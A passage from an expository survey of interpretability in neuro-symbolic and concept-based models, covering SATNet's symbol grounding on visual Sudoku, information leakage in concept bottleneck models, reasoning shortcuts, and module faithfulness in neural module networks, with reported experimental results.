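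| Task | Original loss | Given cells removed from the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Sudoku | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Visual Sudoku | 11.9% | 0% |

Without the leaked labels, the classifier never read digits better than chance. Even with them, eight of the ten runs failed completely, so the 11.9% average comes from two runs that each solved about 60% of boards. In those two runs, the model began to solve boards only after the classifier had learned to read digits.

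Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, reproduced the failures but found that implementation errors explained part of this result. The GPU code that computed gradients had a bug, and the model took its predictions for the given cells from the solver layer instead of directly from the classifier. With both errors fixed, SATNet solved 66.5% of boards with leaked labels, and its results no longer depended heavily on the seed. Without the labels, it still solved none and read 11.6% of the given digits correctly, about as many as guessing among nine digits would.

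The corrected model with leaked labels read 99.0% of the given digits correctly, so a person could safely rely on its symbols. But the symbols were reliable because the model had been trained on digit labels, as any ordinary digit classifier is, so they gave no evidence that solving puzzles can teach a network to read digits.

### A smaller test

Chang and colleagues proposed an easier check for systems of this kind, the MNIST mapping problem. A classifier turns one digit image into ten variables, and the solver layer must learn which of ten other variables to switch on. Only those other ten have labels. Recognizing the digit and learning the one-to-one mapping are each easy alone, so they set the pass mark at 99%.

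SATNet could fail even at this task. When the classifier and solver both learned at a rate of 0.001, SATNet averaged 19.9% accuracy, and nine of ten runs did no better than chance. With an ordinary network in place of the solver, average accuracy was 72.1%. Lowering the classifier's learning rate to a hundredth of the solver's raised SATNet's accuracy to 96.3%, and changing the classifier's optimizer and output function raised it to 99.1%. Too many auxiliary variables could also make training fail. Every SATNet model that Chang and colleagues tested still failed at visual Sudoku when trained without leaked labels.

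Passing this test doesn't show that the intermediate symbols have the right names. If the classifier labels every 3 as a 7, the solver can still produce the correct answer by learning to map that 7 to the output for 3, as long as the classifier gives different digits different labels.

Sudoku's rules also don't determine which name belongs to which digit, because swapping every 3 and every 7 on a solved board gives another valid board, so the labels in the output cells have to determine it. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Image-to-Image Reasoning Tasks* (2021) describes a system that trains without any intermediate feedback, and on Sudoku it has no way to determine which of its internal slots should stand for which digit. On a maze task, the same system puts its symbols in the right slots because each symbol has a distinct role in finding the path.

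### Learning the digits without labels

Topan and colleagues got SATNet to work without leaked labels by first dividing the digit images into nine groups. They did this with InfoGAN, an image-generating network that also learns to sort images by their features, and then trained a small classifier to reproduce the groups. In successful runs the grouping was about 95% accurate, but the groups did not yet have digit labels.

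The names come from the output cells. The solver fills in the board using group numbers, and training compares the cells where it puts group *i* with the cells whose correct answer is digit *j*:

*P*ᵢⱼ = exp(−BCE(*y*ⱼ, *ŷ*ᵢ))

Here *y*ⱼ marks the cells whose correct answer is *j*, and *ŷ*ᵢ gives the model's probability of group *i* in each cell. The score is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 for a very poor one. The Symbol Grounding Loss rewards the solver when each group closely matches some digit. The classifier stays fixed during this stage. By the end, the model gets only 22.3% of cells right, but that is enough to show which group belongs to which digit. Training then continues with this matching fixed, using the ordinary loss and updating the classifier again.

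The last step, called proofreading, inserts a layer between the classifier and the solver and trains only that layer. At first, the layer passes its input through almost unchanged. Proofreading raised the share of boards solved from 62.8% to 64.8%, a gain smaller than the variation of about three points between runs. It also makes the model slightly harder to read, because the solver receives an altered version of the digits that the classifier reports.

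The final 64.8% is close to the 66.5% that the corrected SATNet reached with leaked labels, and the model classifies 98.9% of the given digits correctly. So digit labels are not necessary, although an algorithm must be able to sort the digits by appearance into a known number of groups. The later stages fail when grouping accuracy is below about 88%, as it was in four of ten InfoGAN runs.

In *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) got better results without a symbolic layer. Their model is a transformer, the type of network used in current language models. It applies the same block to all 81 cells 32 times in training and 64 times in testing. The training loss excludes the given cells. On the same test set, their model solved 93.5% of boards and Topan and colleagues' method solved 64.8%. On harder boards, with 17 to 34 given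 digits, their model solved 75.6% and Topan and colleagues' method solved none.

The 93.5% is also well above the supposed limit of 75%. That limit is based on a classifier that reads each image separately, whereas this transformer can probably use the rest of the board to interpret an unclear digit. Topan and colleagues had already questioned the limit, arguing that a solver can sometimes recover from a misread digit. When they changed one given digit in ordinary puzzles, SATNet still solved 3.2% of the boards that remained solvable.

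On the harder boards, the transformer learned to read 99.36% of the given digits correctly without any labels for them. But Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes filled in every empty cell correctly despite misreading a given digit. They say this is because the transformer reasons with its internal vectors, whereas SATNet classifies the digits first and then solves the puzzle. The digit the transformer reports for a given cell is therefore a separate output that the solution need not depend on, as in a network that predicts concepts and the answer side by side.

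Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, kept an explicit solver and still trained without labels for the given cells. During training, the solver infers the missing digits from the labelled ones using the rules learned so far, and the model then learns from the completed board.

### Reading the rules from the weights

Even if the digits are right, SATNet's rules are numbers in a matrix, *S*. In the original design, an *S* containing only 1, −1 and 0 is a list of clauses, so rounding the trained values might make the rules readable. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, tried this on 4 × 4 Sudoku, where SATNet solved 99.89% of test puzzles. They rounded the trained *S* at every possible threshold and gave the resulting clauses to an exact solver. None of the rounded versions solved a single puzzle.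 When they instead wrote the true Sudoku rules into *S*, SATNet solved only 53.95%.

Exclusive-or shows why *S* can't simply be a list of the rules. Writing its four clauses into *S* gives a matrix *C* in which every weight between two different variables is zero, so the layer has nothing to minimize even though the clauses are correct. Yet SATNet learns this function perfectly from examples, so the trained *S* must encode it in some other way.

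Li and colleagues therefore decode *C* instead. Each entry of *C* rewards or penalizes two variables for being equal, and they translate these rewards and penalties into weighted logical clauses. On 4 × 4 Sudoku, an exact solver using the decoded clauses solved every test puzzle. Li and colleagues also checked all of the roughly 85,000 puzzles with a unique solution and no superfluous given digits, and the decoded clauses always led to that solution.

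They also changed the weights directly. In a version of SATNet that learns *C* itself, they added extra weights that encode the rule that a cell can't hold two digits. The network then solved all the test puzzles, including those it had previously failed. This is good evidence that *C* works as a set of constraints inside the model, because adding a rule had the expected effect.

The check is weaker evidence that people can read the rules. It shows that the decoded clauses give the same answers as Sudoku's rules (behavioural faithfulness), but the clauses needn't resemble anything a player would recognize, and some refer to unnamed auxiliary variables. On the full 9 × 9 game, the decoding produces hundreds of thousands of clauses. After hours of computation, the solvers could neither confirm that these were equivalent to Sudoku's rules nor find a counterexample.

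Defresne and colleagues get readable rules by restricting their form. For every pair of cells, their network produces a 9 × 9 table with a penalty for each combination of digits. If the two cells share a row, column or box, the table should have positive penalties along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the two digits must differ. For all other pairs, it should contain only zeros. A board has 3,240 pairs of cells, of which 810 need the rule, so a person or a short program can check them all. After training on 100 boards with symbolic digits, the model solved all 1,000 of the hardest test boards. However, the designer must know beforehand that rules about pairs of cells are enough.

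The tables also show when the model has learned only some of the rules. Defresne and colleagues first trained it with a standard loss that predicts each cell from all the others. The other digits in a row determine the missing one, so the model could predict every cell after learning only the rule for rows, or only the one for columns or boxes. It learned such a subset, left the other tables at zero and failed completely on the test boards. When they had the model ignore ten randomly chosen cells at each prediction, it had to learn the remaining rules.

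## Concept models whose scores carry more than their names

Concept bottleneck models, such as the arthritis grader that looks for bone spurs, usually have labels for their concepts, unlike the digit adders and SATNet, which had to find their symbols without labels. Koh and colleagues write such a model's prediction as *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* scores the named concepts and *f*, often a single layer of weights, turns the scores into an answer. They found these models about as accurate as ordinary networks trained end to end. With a label for every concept, a person can check the grounding, but it is harder to check what else a score contains.

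Designers can train the two parts separately or together. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept labels and never sees a score from *g*. In sequential training, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from its scores. In joint training, both learn at once by minimizing

λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the answers)

where λ sets how much the concepts count. If λ is 0, the concept labels have no influence and the model is an ordinary network.

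### From yes-or-no answers to vectors

A hard concept is 0 or 1, while a soft concept is a probability, such as 0.68. Some models instead pass on the logit, a raw score that can be any real number and from which the network computes the probability.

Designers moved towards richer codes because they were losing accuracy. A list of concepts seldom contains everything the task needs, and if two sparrows match on every listed attribute, no rule about those attributes can separate them. Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, give each concept a pair of vectors computed from the image, *c*⁺ for "present" and *c*⁻ for "absent", along with a probability *ĉ*. For each concept, the final layer receives the mixture

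*ĉ* · *c*⁺ + (1 − *ĉ*) · *c*⁻

Training only requires *ĉ* to match the concept label, so the vectors can also hold anything else that helps with the answer. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) points to a result on a standard set of bird photographs with 112 attributes and 200 species. Removing up to 90% of the attributes left the accuracy of concept embedding models essentially unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model recognizes a bird by its listed attributes.

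### How a score gives away the species

Leakage can occur even when a concept's score is a single probability rather than a vector. Suppose a model has one concept, "has wings", and must tell apart two equally common species that both have wings. The concept's true value is 1 for every photograph, so a final layer that received only that value would be right half the time.

Suppose *g* gives 0.62 to photographs of species A and 0.68 to photographs of species B. If scores above 0.5 count as "yes", the concept is correct every time. But the final layer can compute the probability of species B as σ(100*c* − 65), where *c* is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This gives σ(−3), about 0.05, for species A and σ(3), about 0.95, for species B. The model gets every species right but prints the same reason, "has wings: yes", for both.

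Joint training favors this code. With the usual cross-entropy losses and λ = 1, a model that scores every photograph 0.99 for wings and guesses the species has a loss of about 0.70 per photograph, nearly all of it from the species. The leaky model's loss is only 0.48, with 0.43 from its less confident wing scores and 0.05 from the species. Raising λ to 2 reverses the order, giving the leaky model a loss of 0.91 against 0.71. But the network can then move its two wing scores to 0.93 and 0.99, keeping the same distance between them, which lowers its loss to 0.13. The stronger supervision makes the wing scores look better, but they still encode the species.

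Correcting the score exposes the leak. Suppose a user looking at a bird of species A sees a score of 0.62, confirms that the bird has wings, and sets the score to 1. The final layer of the first code then computes σ(35), which is almost exactly 1, and outputs "species B", even though the model's answer was right before the correction.

### The first experiments

In 2021, Margeloiu applied methods for explaining trained networks to concept models and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Joint training was the main suspected cause, since it rewards *g* for passing on information about the answer. The natural remedy was to train *g* independently of the task.

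Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues tested that remedy on handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). The model had to classify each digit as odd or even, using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and their true labels were useless for the task. They trained *g* first, froze it, and trained *f* on its two probabilities. The model was right 69% of the time instead of the expected 50%.

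Nobody had trained the scores to encode parity. A network's probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the network's boundary between 4s and everything else, and this distance differs between digits. Mahinpei and colleagues compared the scores with each image's position along the direction in which the images vary most. That position alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy, and its correlation with the "is a 4" score was −0.72.

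In a second experiment, they generated three independent numbers and trained models to predict whether at least two were positive. The concept model had concepts for the signs of the first two numbers but none for the third. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A network given the two true signs reached 0.875, the best possible from those signs alone, because the answer depends on the third number whenever the first two signs differ. The jointly trained concept model reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried information about the third number's sign. Each score predicted that sign with an AUC of about 0.75.

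Mahinpei and colleagues also gave the model an unnamed slot for the missing concept, the third sign, to try to keep extra information out of the named ones. This didn't work, because the slot did not consistently match the third sign and sometimes picked up information about the other two. Removing correlations between the concepts did not stop the leakage either. Parisini and colleagues list Havasi and colleagues (2022) among those who linked leakage to missing concepts and added unlabelled channels for the missing information. However, the model may come to rely on such a channel and bypass the named concepts.

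### Correcting every concept

Parisini and colleagues used the user's correction as a systematic test. They chose pairs of models that looked equally good by ordinary measures, replaced every predicted concept with its true value, and compared the resulting accuracy with that of a final layer trained on the true concepts. The last column of the table below gives the shortfall. The synthetic data consist of a table of numbers (TabularToy) and two sets of pictures of simple shapes.

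| Data | Concept code | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logits, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

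The two 3dshapes models predict every concept and answer correctly. When someone supplies the true concepts, one model's answer accuracy stays at 100% and the other's drops to about 33%. A user can't tell from the usual accuracy figures which model is safe to correct.

A bad result on this test is strong evidence of leakage, but a good one doesn't show that a model is free of it. Concept embedding models often respond well to corrections because their training procedure randomly replaces predicted concepts with the true ones. Each correction selects whichever of the two vectors matches the truth, so the network can learn to put more information about the answer into the matching vector than into the other. When a user later confirms that the bird has wings, the model receives a vector with more information about the species, and its answer improves for a reason that has little to do with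 wings. Parisini and colleagues found this effect in two of the five datasets they examined, including the bird dataset. Concept embedding models trained without random corrections usually respond only mildly to a user's corrections.

### Measuring the surplus

A more direct test compares how much the learned score and the true concept reveal about the answer. Parisini and colleagues use mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept *i* is

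CTLᵢ = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ, *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ, *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

where *ĉ*ᵢ is the learned score, *c*ᵢ the true value, *y* the answer and *H*(*y*) the total uncertainty about the answer. In the wings example the true concept gives 0 bits about the species, the score gives 1 bit, and the uncertainty is 1 bit, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A companion score, interconcept leakage or ICL, measures how much more two learned concepts reveal about each other than their true values do.

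Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the shortfall after correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, which uses extra networks trained to predict one concept from the score of another, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, as the codes for wings would suggest. Its lowest level was higher for logits than for probabilities.

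*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies both scores to four kinds of model, using one training run of each:

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept model (ProbCBM) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept model (ECBM) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model looks almost free of leakage, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A leakage score therefore means little until someone has checked that the concepts affect the answer. For concept embeddings, the score also depends on where leakage is measured. Parisini and colleagues found that as λ rises, the extra information disappears from the probabilities and collects in the vectors, which are what the final layer uses.

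Other measures serve a similar purpose. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well learned and true concepts predict the answer, starting with the concepts least related to it. It gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" to help predict "male". Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, validated another information-based measure mainly on synthetic data and found its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it.

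### What hard concepts cost

The obvious remedy is to force every score to 0 or 1, so that 0.62 and 0.68 both become 1. The price depends on the list of concepts. Parisini and colleagues trained final layers on the true yes-or-no values, first with the full list and then with a significant part of it removed:

| Data | Accuracy with the full list | Accuracy with the reduced list |
|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 100% | 78.6% |
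| dSprites | 100% | 74.9% |
| 3dshapes | 100% | 65.5% |
| Bird species | 100% | 83.6% |
| Skin lesions | 99.9% | 84.0% |

These figures are roughly the best a hard model could do if it recognized every concept perfectly. Hard concepts barely lower performance when the concept list is sufficient, but they lower it by between 16 and 34 percentage points when the list is insufficient. A soft model can recover some of that loss through leakage. In 14 of 15 comparisons, soft models trained on the reduced list leaked more than those trained on the full one.

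A final layer that is too simple has a similar effect. When the true rule was non-linear, a linear layer trained on the true concepts reached only 69% to 86%, and soft models with such a layer leaked more in 7 of 9 comparisons. Some designers choose a linear layer because people can read its weights, but the simpler this layer is, the more the model may rely on information in the decimals of the concept scores, which people can't read.

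Parisini and colleagues recommend first testing whether any final layer can solve the task from the true concepts. If none can, and nobody can add more concepts, they recommend not using a concept model for that dataset. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of those concepts records. If the model encodes signs of spread in the aggressiveness score, a doctor who corrects that score changes the recommendation for the wrong reason.

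*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) is more tolerant. It rejects only leakage from one concept into another, and accepts extra information about the answer as useful for accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, provided the designer controls it well. That seems defensible if the extra information has its own visible channel. If it is mixed into a named concept's score, a reader can't separate it from the concept.

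*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats rounding as an ad hoc version of a more general remedy, the information bottleneck, which compresses a representation while keeping its information about a chosen factor. Rounding also does not remove all leakage. Parisini and colleagues regard hard models as free of leakage by definition, but they mean models whose final layer learned from true labels and so could not learn a hidden code. If *f* learns from the rounded outputs of *g*, many yes-or-no answers can still describe an image jointly, and ten of them can distinguish up to 1,024 groups. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured more about handwritten digits than one might expect.

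### Rules chosen by vectors

The Deep Concept Reasoner is designed to combine the accuracy of concept embeddings with a rule that people can read. In *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) object that the individual entries of a concept vector, such as [2.3, 0.3, −3.5, …] for "yellow", have no meaning. Their model therefore uses the vectors only to construct a rule, which it then evaluates on the concepts' truth degrees, which are scores between 0 and 1.

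For each class, two small networks read each concept's vector. One returns the concept's role, near 1 if the concept should be true for this class and near 0 if it should be false. The other returns its relevance, near 1 to keep the concept in the rule and near 0 to drop it. The model computes a value ℓᵢ for how well the truth degree of concept *i* matches its role, and combines these values with its relevance *r*ᵢ:

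*y* = minᵢ max(1 − *r*ᵢ, ℓᵢ)

An irrelevant concept contributes 1, so it can't lower the minimum. For a banana that is soft, yellow and not round, the networks might treat "soft" as irrelevant and require "yellow" and "not round". Both requirements hold, so *y* is 1 and the printed rule is "banana if yellow and not round".

Barbiero and colleagues call the result "a totally interpretable decision". This is fair for the last step, because the model executes the rule it prints. But it writes a new rule for each input, and the vectors that determine the rule depend on the whole image. Suppose the next picture shows a yellow courgette, also soft and not round. Its three truth degrees equal the banana's, so any fixed rule about them would give both objects the same answer. The Deep Concept Reasoner can print "banana if yellow and round" for the courgette and correctly evaluate that rule as false.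 A reader would learn that the first object is a banana because it isn't round, and that the second isn't a banana for the same reason. The model executed both rules as printed, but the information that distinguished the two objects remained in the vectors.

The reported results suggest that the vectors contribute in this way. The Deep Concept Reasoner had its largest advantage over readable models that use truth degrees alone, about 25% in AUC, on tasks where the truth degrees lack information by construction. One of these tasks used photographs of faces, and the concepts available in testing only partly overlapped with those used in training. The readable models did little better than chance, while the Deep Concept Reasoner still generalized well. Barbiero and colleagues attribute this to the extra information in the vectors.

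On simpler tasks the rules look right. The model learned to add digits without being given digit labels or the addition rule. It reached 97.4% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for DeepProbLog and 98.0% for Logic Tensor Networks, which were both given the rule. Its rule for a sum of 17 was that one image shows a 9 and the other an 8. Barbiero and colleagues also report error rates of at most 0.02% for rules on three tasks. These rates compare each rule rounded to true-or-false logic with the model's unrounded rule, so they show that rounding changes little, but they don't test whether a rule holds for other inputs with the same concepts. The model can also combine the rules from all training examples into one formula per class, but Barbiero and colleagues warn that this formula may not match the model's exact reasoning.

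*CLMN* (2025) uses similar networks for role and relevance in a language model. It acknowledges that a classifier based only on the learned rules would perform badly because it doesn't fully use the feature vectors. If the final prediction also draws on those vectors, the rule explains only part of that prediction.

### When a learned concept matches a human one

Leakage scores compare statistics, which can mislead when concepts occur together. If nearly all the long-necked birds in a collection are white, a perfect score for "long neck" will also predict "white". Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, therefore give a causal account, based on what would happen if someone changed one property of the scene and left another alone.

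Marconato, Passerini and Teso show formally that leakage is a failure of disentanglement. In their model, separate factors in the world, such as an object's colour and shape, cause an image, and the network encodes the image as a set of learned concepts. The concepts are disentangled if each depends on at most one factor. To test a concept, one holds a factor fixed, sets the others to different values, and records the largest change in the concept's distribution. The average of this largest change over the values of the fixed factor must be zero. A perfect score for "long neck" passes, because painting the bird black doesn't affect it. The "has wings" score fails, because replacing species A with species B while keeping the wings moves it from 0.62 to 0.68.

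They hold interpretable concepts to a stricter requirement, which they call alignment. A score that depends only on an animal's size is disentangled, but it might be high for medium-sized animals and low for both small and large ones, and anyone who read it as "large" would misunderstand it. Alignment also depends on the reader. In their example, the word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to the patient.

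The account makes clear what it means for a concept to deserve its name, but it is hard to apply to real photographs. A researcher can change an object's colour in a rendered scene while keeping its shape, but there is usually no matching picture of a wild bird in which only one thing has changed.

### Learning the concepts and the rule together

With fixed rules, a model can reach right answers through wrong symbols, as the digit adders did. If the model also learns the rule, a wrong rule can compensate for wrong concepts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call this a joint reasoning shortcut. They don't count harmless renaming, such as when a model swaps the names of two concepts and its rule swaps them back.

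In the main example, a model sees two digits and says whether their sum is odd. The training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, but never even-odd. A model can reduce every digit to 0 for even and 1 for odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the correct answers, 0, 0 and 1, on the three kinds of training pair, but −1 on an even-odd pair. Both the concepts and the rule are wrong, which can't be detected from the training answers.

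A task has many more shortcuts when the model also learns the rule. For the parity task with digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model learns it. They also prove that if a task has no shortcuts among definite concepts and rules, a model that fits the training data perfectly must have learned the intended concepts and rule. The proof assumes that spreading probability over several concepts never makes the model's answer more certain.

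They trained a concept bottleneck model without concept labels on four tasks. The F1 scores below cover its answers, its concepts after the best possible matching of names, and its learned rule when given the true concepts:

| Task | Answers | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Scenes of simple objects (Clevr) | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
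| Driving photographs (BDD-OIA) | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

With all digit pairs available, digit addition has no joint shortcuts, so the model recovers both the digits and the rule from sums alone. Addition is therefore a poor test case for such models, including the Deep Concept Reasoner. When the task is changed slightly, from addition to parity, the concepts are nearly worthless.

Concept labels help less than one would hope. On the parity task without even-odd pairs, Bortolotti and colleagues found that labelling every digit in training raised the F1 for answers on even-odd pairs from 0.01 to 0.40. The model still usually failed because its rule had been trained only on the other pairs. Adding direct training of the rule on true digits raised the score to 0.97. Even then, the learned rule scored only 0.69 on the new pairs when given the true digits instead of the model's own concept scores.

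## Neural module networks whose modules do not do what they are called

A concept model's readable part is a list of scores. In a neural module network, the readable part is a program, and each step of the program is a small trained network called a module. Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced the design in 2016 for answering questions about pictures. "How many black dogs are there?" becomes

count(filter[black](find[dogs]))

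The program runs from the inside out. The find module receives the word "dogs" and gives every region of the picture a probability of showing a dog. The filter module takes those probabilities and the word "black", and should keep only the regions with black dogs. The count module returns their number.

These networks appeal to people because the program seems to show the model's reasoning, so that a person can trace an error to a single module. But the networks usually train end to end, so nothing forces the `find` module to locate dogs as long as the final count is right. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured every module's output. They point out that earlier researchers had mostly judged the modules by looking at a few examples.

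### Checking every module

For images, they used NLVR2, a dataset in which a model sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. "All the dogs are black" becomes a comparison of two counts:

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

Subramanian and colleagues supplied the intended program for each sentence, so a mistake in translating the sentence into a program could not affect the result. They built the modules on LXMERT, a transformer that processes a sentence together with the regions of an image. An object detector proposes 36 boxes per image, and modules such as find and filter give each box a probability.

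Experts then drew the boxes that these modules should have returned for 536 examples. A box counts as correct if the module gives it a probability above 0.5 and it sufficiently overlaps one the experts drew. Subramanian and colleagues call the resulting F1 score module-wise faithfulness. It measures how closely each module's output matches what a person would expect from its name. Because the detector misses some objects, even perfect modules could score at most 0.89.

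| Model | Accuracy | Faithfulness F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by plain sum | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counting by graph | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph, with isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph, with pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible version's intermediate outputs are mostly wrong, although it adds a readable program to LXMERT and loses only half a percentage point of accuracy. In one picture, its find module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, and the count module still returned the correct number, three.

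The score of 0.11 depends partly on the scoring method. Subramanian and colleagues averaged F1 over examples. Averaging over individual module calls instead gives the flexible version 0.39 and the best version 0.55. Counting a box as an error only when it misses the experts' boxes entirely gives 0.25 and 0.62. The flexible version comes last and the best version first under every scoring method they tried, so their ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap between them.

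### How one module takes over another's work

The flexible counting module receives more than the probabilities. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of box *i* and *v*ᵢ is a vector of its visual features, the module computes

Σ *p*ᵢ *v*ᵢ

and passes the result through a small network that returns a number. Suppose find gives every box a probability of 0.1. The sum is then a blend of the whole picture, and LXMERT has already mixed information from the sentence into the features. The counting network can learn to estimate the number of dogs from this blend, in which case find has nothing left to do. Leakage in concept models has a similar effect, but there the extra information travels in the score itself.

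The remedy is a counting module that has no access to the features, the simplest of which just adds up the probabilities. If find and filter put 0.1 on each of 36 boxes for every picture, the sum is always 3.6, so the model can only improve its counts by improving the outputs of find and filter. This raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.28 but lowered accuracy by about three points. A plain sum also miscounts. It counts a dog twice if two boxes surround it, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5% add up to one dog. The graph version learns to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes, using fewer than 300 parameters, and recovers some of the lost accuracy. Neither version rules out reasoning shortcuts, since a model asked to count dogs can still reach 3 by selecting three boxes around cats.

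Word vectors can also cause one module to do another's work. In a transformer, the vector for a word depends on the words around it, so in the phrase "red car" the vector for "car" may already contain "red". The find module can then return only the red cars, which leaves the filter module with nothing to remove. The final answer may be right, but someone who reads the output of find[car] as a list of all the cars will be misled. In one test picture, find[llamas] selected no llamas. Subramanian and colleagues suspect the module was searching for llamas that were eating, because the sentence contained the word "eating".

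To prevent this, they blanked out the words that a module wasn't supposed to use. The find module then selected the llamas correctly. Across the dataset, this change alone raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.33 and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

Finally, a module may learn to perform an extra operation because the program has no module for it. To find the longest touchdown in a football report, the program should be find-max-num(find[touchdown]), where find returns all the touchdowns and find-max-num picks the largest number. Without find-max-num, the program is just find[touchdown], and training pushes the find module to return only the longest touchdown. The remedy is to provide a separate module for each basic operation.

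Besides removing these opportunities, a designer can train the modules directly on their intended tasks. Subramanian and colleagues first trained the find and filter modules on simple questions with labelled objects from another dataset, GQA, such as "Are there any red cars?" This raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36 without lowering accuracy. Combining this training with isolated words gave the highest faithfulness, 0.47.

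That still leaves a large gap below 0.89, though not all of it comes from modules performing each other's functions. The average score was 0.71 for find[dogs] but 0.05 for find[safety pin], probably because dogs are common in the dataset and safety pins are rare. A module that fails to recognize safety pins may still have the function its name suggests, but perform it poorly. Things such as water and grass also score badly because it is hard to draw a box around them.

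### The same test on written passages

Subramanian and colleagues ran a second test on DROP, a dataset of questions about written passages, many requiring arithmetic or comparison. Here, modules such as `find` distribute probability over the words of the passage. The model also has to generate its own programs, and 4,000 of the training questions come with a program to learn from. For 215 other questions, people marked the text each module should select.

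The score is a form of cross-entropy. It is the negative logarithm of the total probability that the module gives to the words in each marked stretch, summed over all the stretches. Lower is better, but even a perfect score can be above zero, because a module has only a total probability of 1 to distribute. If it correctly divides this equally between three touchdowns, it scores 3 × log 3, or about 3.3. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models on the same questions, but hard to interpret by themselves.

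| Training | Version | F1 for answers | Cross-entropy of modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | With a direct-answer module | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| Answers only | Without it | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Answers and programs | No labels for module outputs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Answers and programs | No sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| Answers and programs | Some labels for module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |

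The model that learned from programs without labels for module outputs had the worst modules of the five. Evidently, training a network on the right program does not teach it what each step should do. Labelling some outputs lowered the cross-entropy from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers. The labels were guesses, made by simple rules, about which numbers and dates the relevant modules should return. Yet the general find module also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6, because the modules train together.

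The effect of removing the sorting and comparison modules is less clear. Subramanian and colleagues say that it made faithfulness significantly worse. The resulting score of 8.4 is worse than 6.5, but better than the 11.2 of the model with all its modules and no output labels. Their clearest evidence is an example in which find, trained without the sorting modules, missed one of the touchdown runs in a passage.

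The extract-answer module predicts the answer directly from the passage. It handles questions that the other modules can't express, but it also lets the model bypass those modules. When a program consists of extract-answer alone, the other modules get no training from that question, and the underlying language model learns to do the reasoning internally. Removing extract-answer improved the modules' cross-entropy from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered answer F1 from 63.5 to 60.8. A designer who wants a readable program has to accept that loss or create new modules for the questions that the existing ones can't express.

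### Whether better modules generalize better

On images, Subramanian and colleagues found that more faithful models, whose modules come closer to doing the jobs they are named for, handled new programs no better than less faithful ones. The least faithful model tended to do best. They trained models on programs of at most seven modules and tested them on longer ones, and trained models on programs with at most one filter and tested them on programs with several. They also tested models on combinations of filter and with-relation (a module for relations between objects) that were absent from training.

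On text, the result was the opposite. The training questions asked for maximums or used "greater than", and the test questions asked for minimums or used "less than". Answer F1 on the test questions was 78.3 with labels for module outputs and 32.3 without them.

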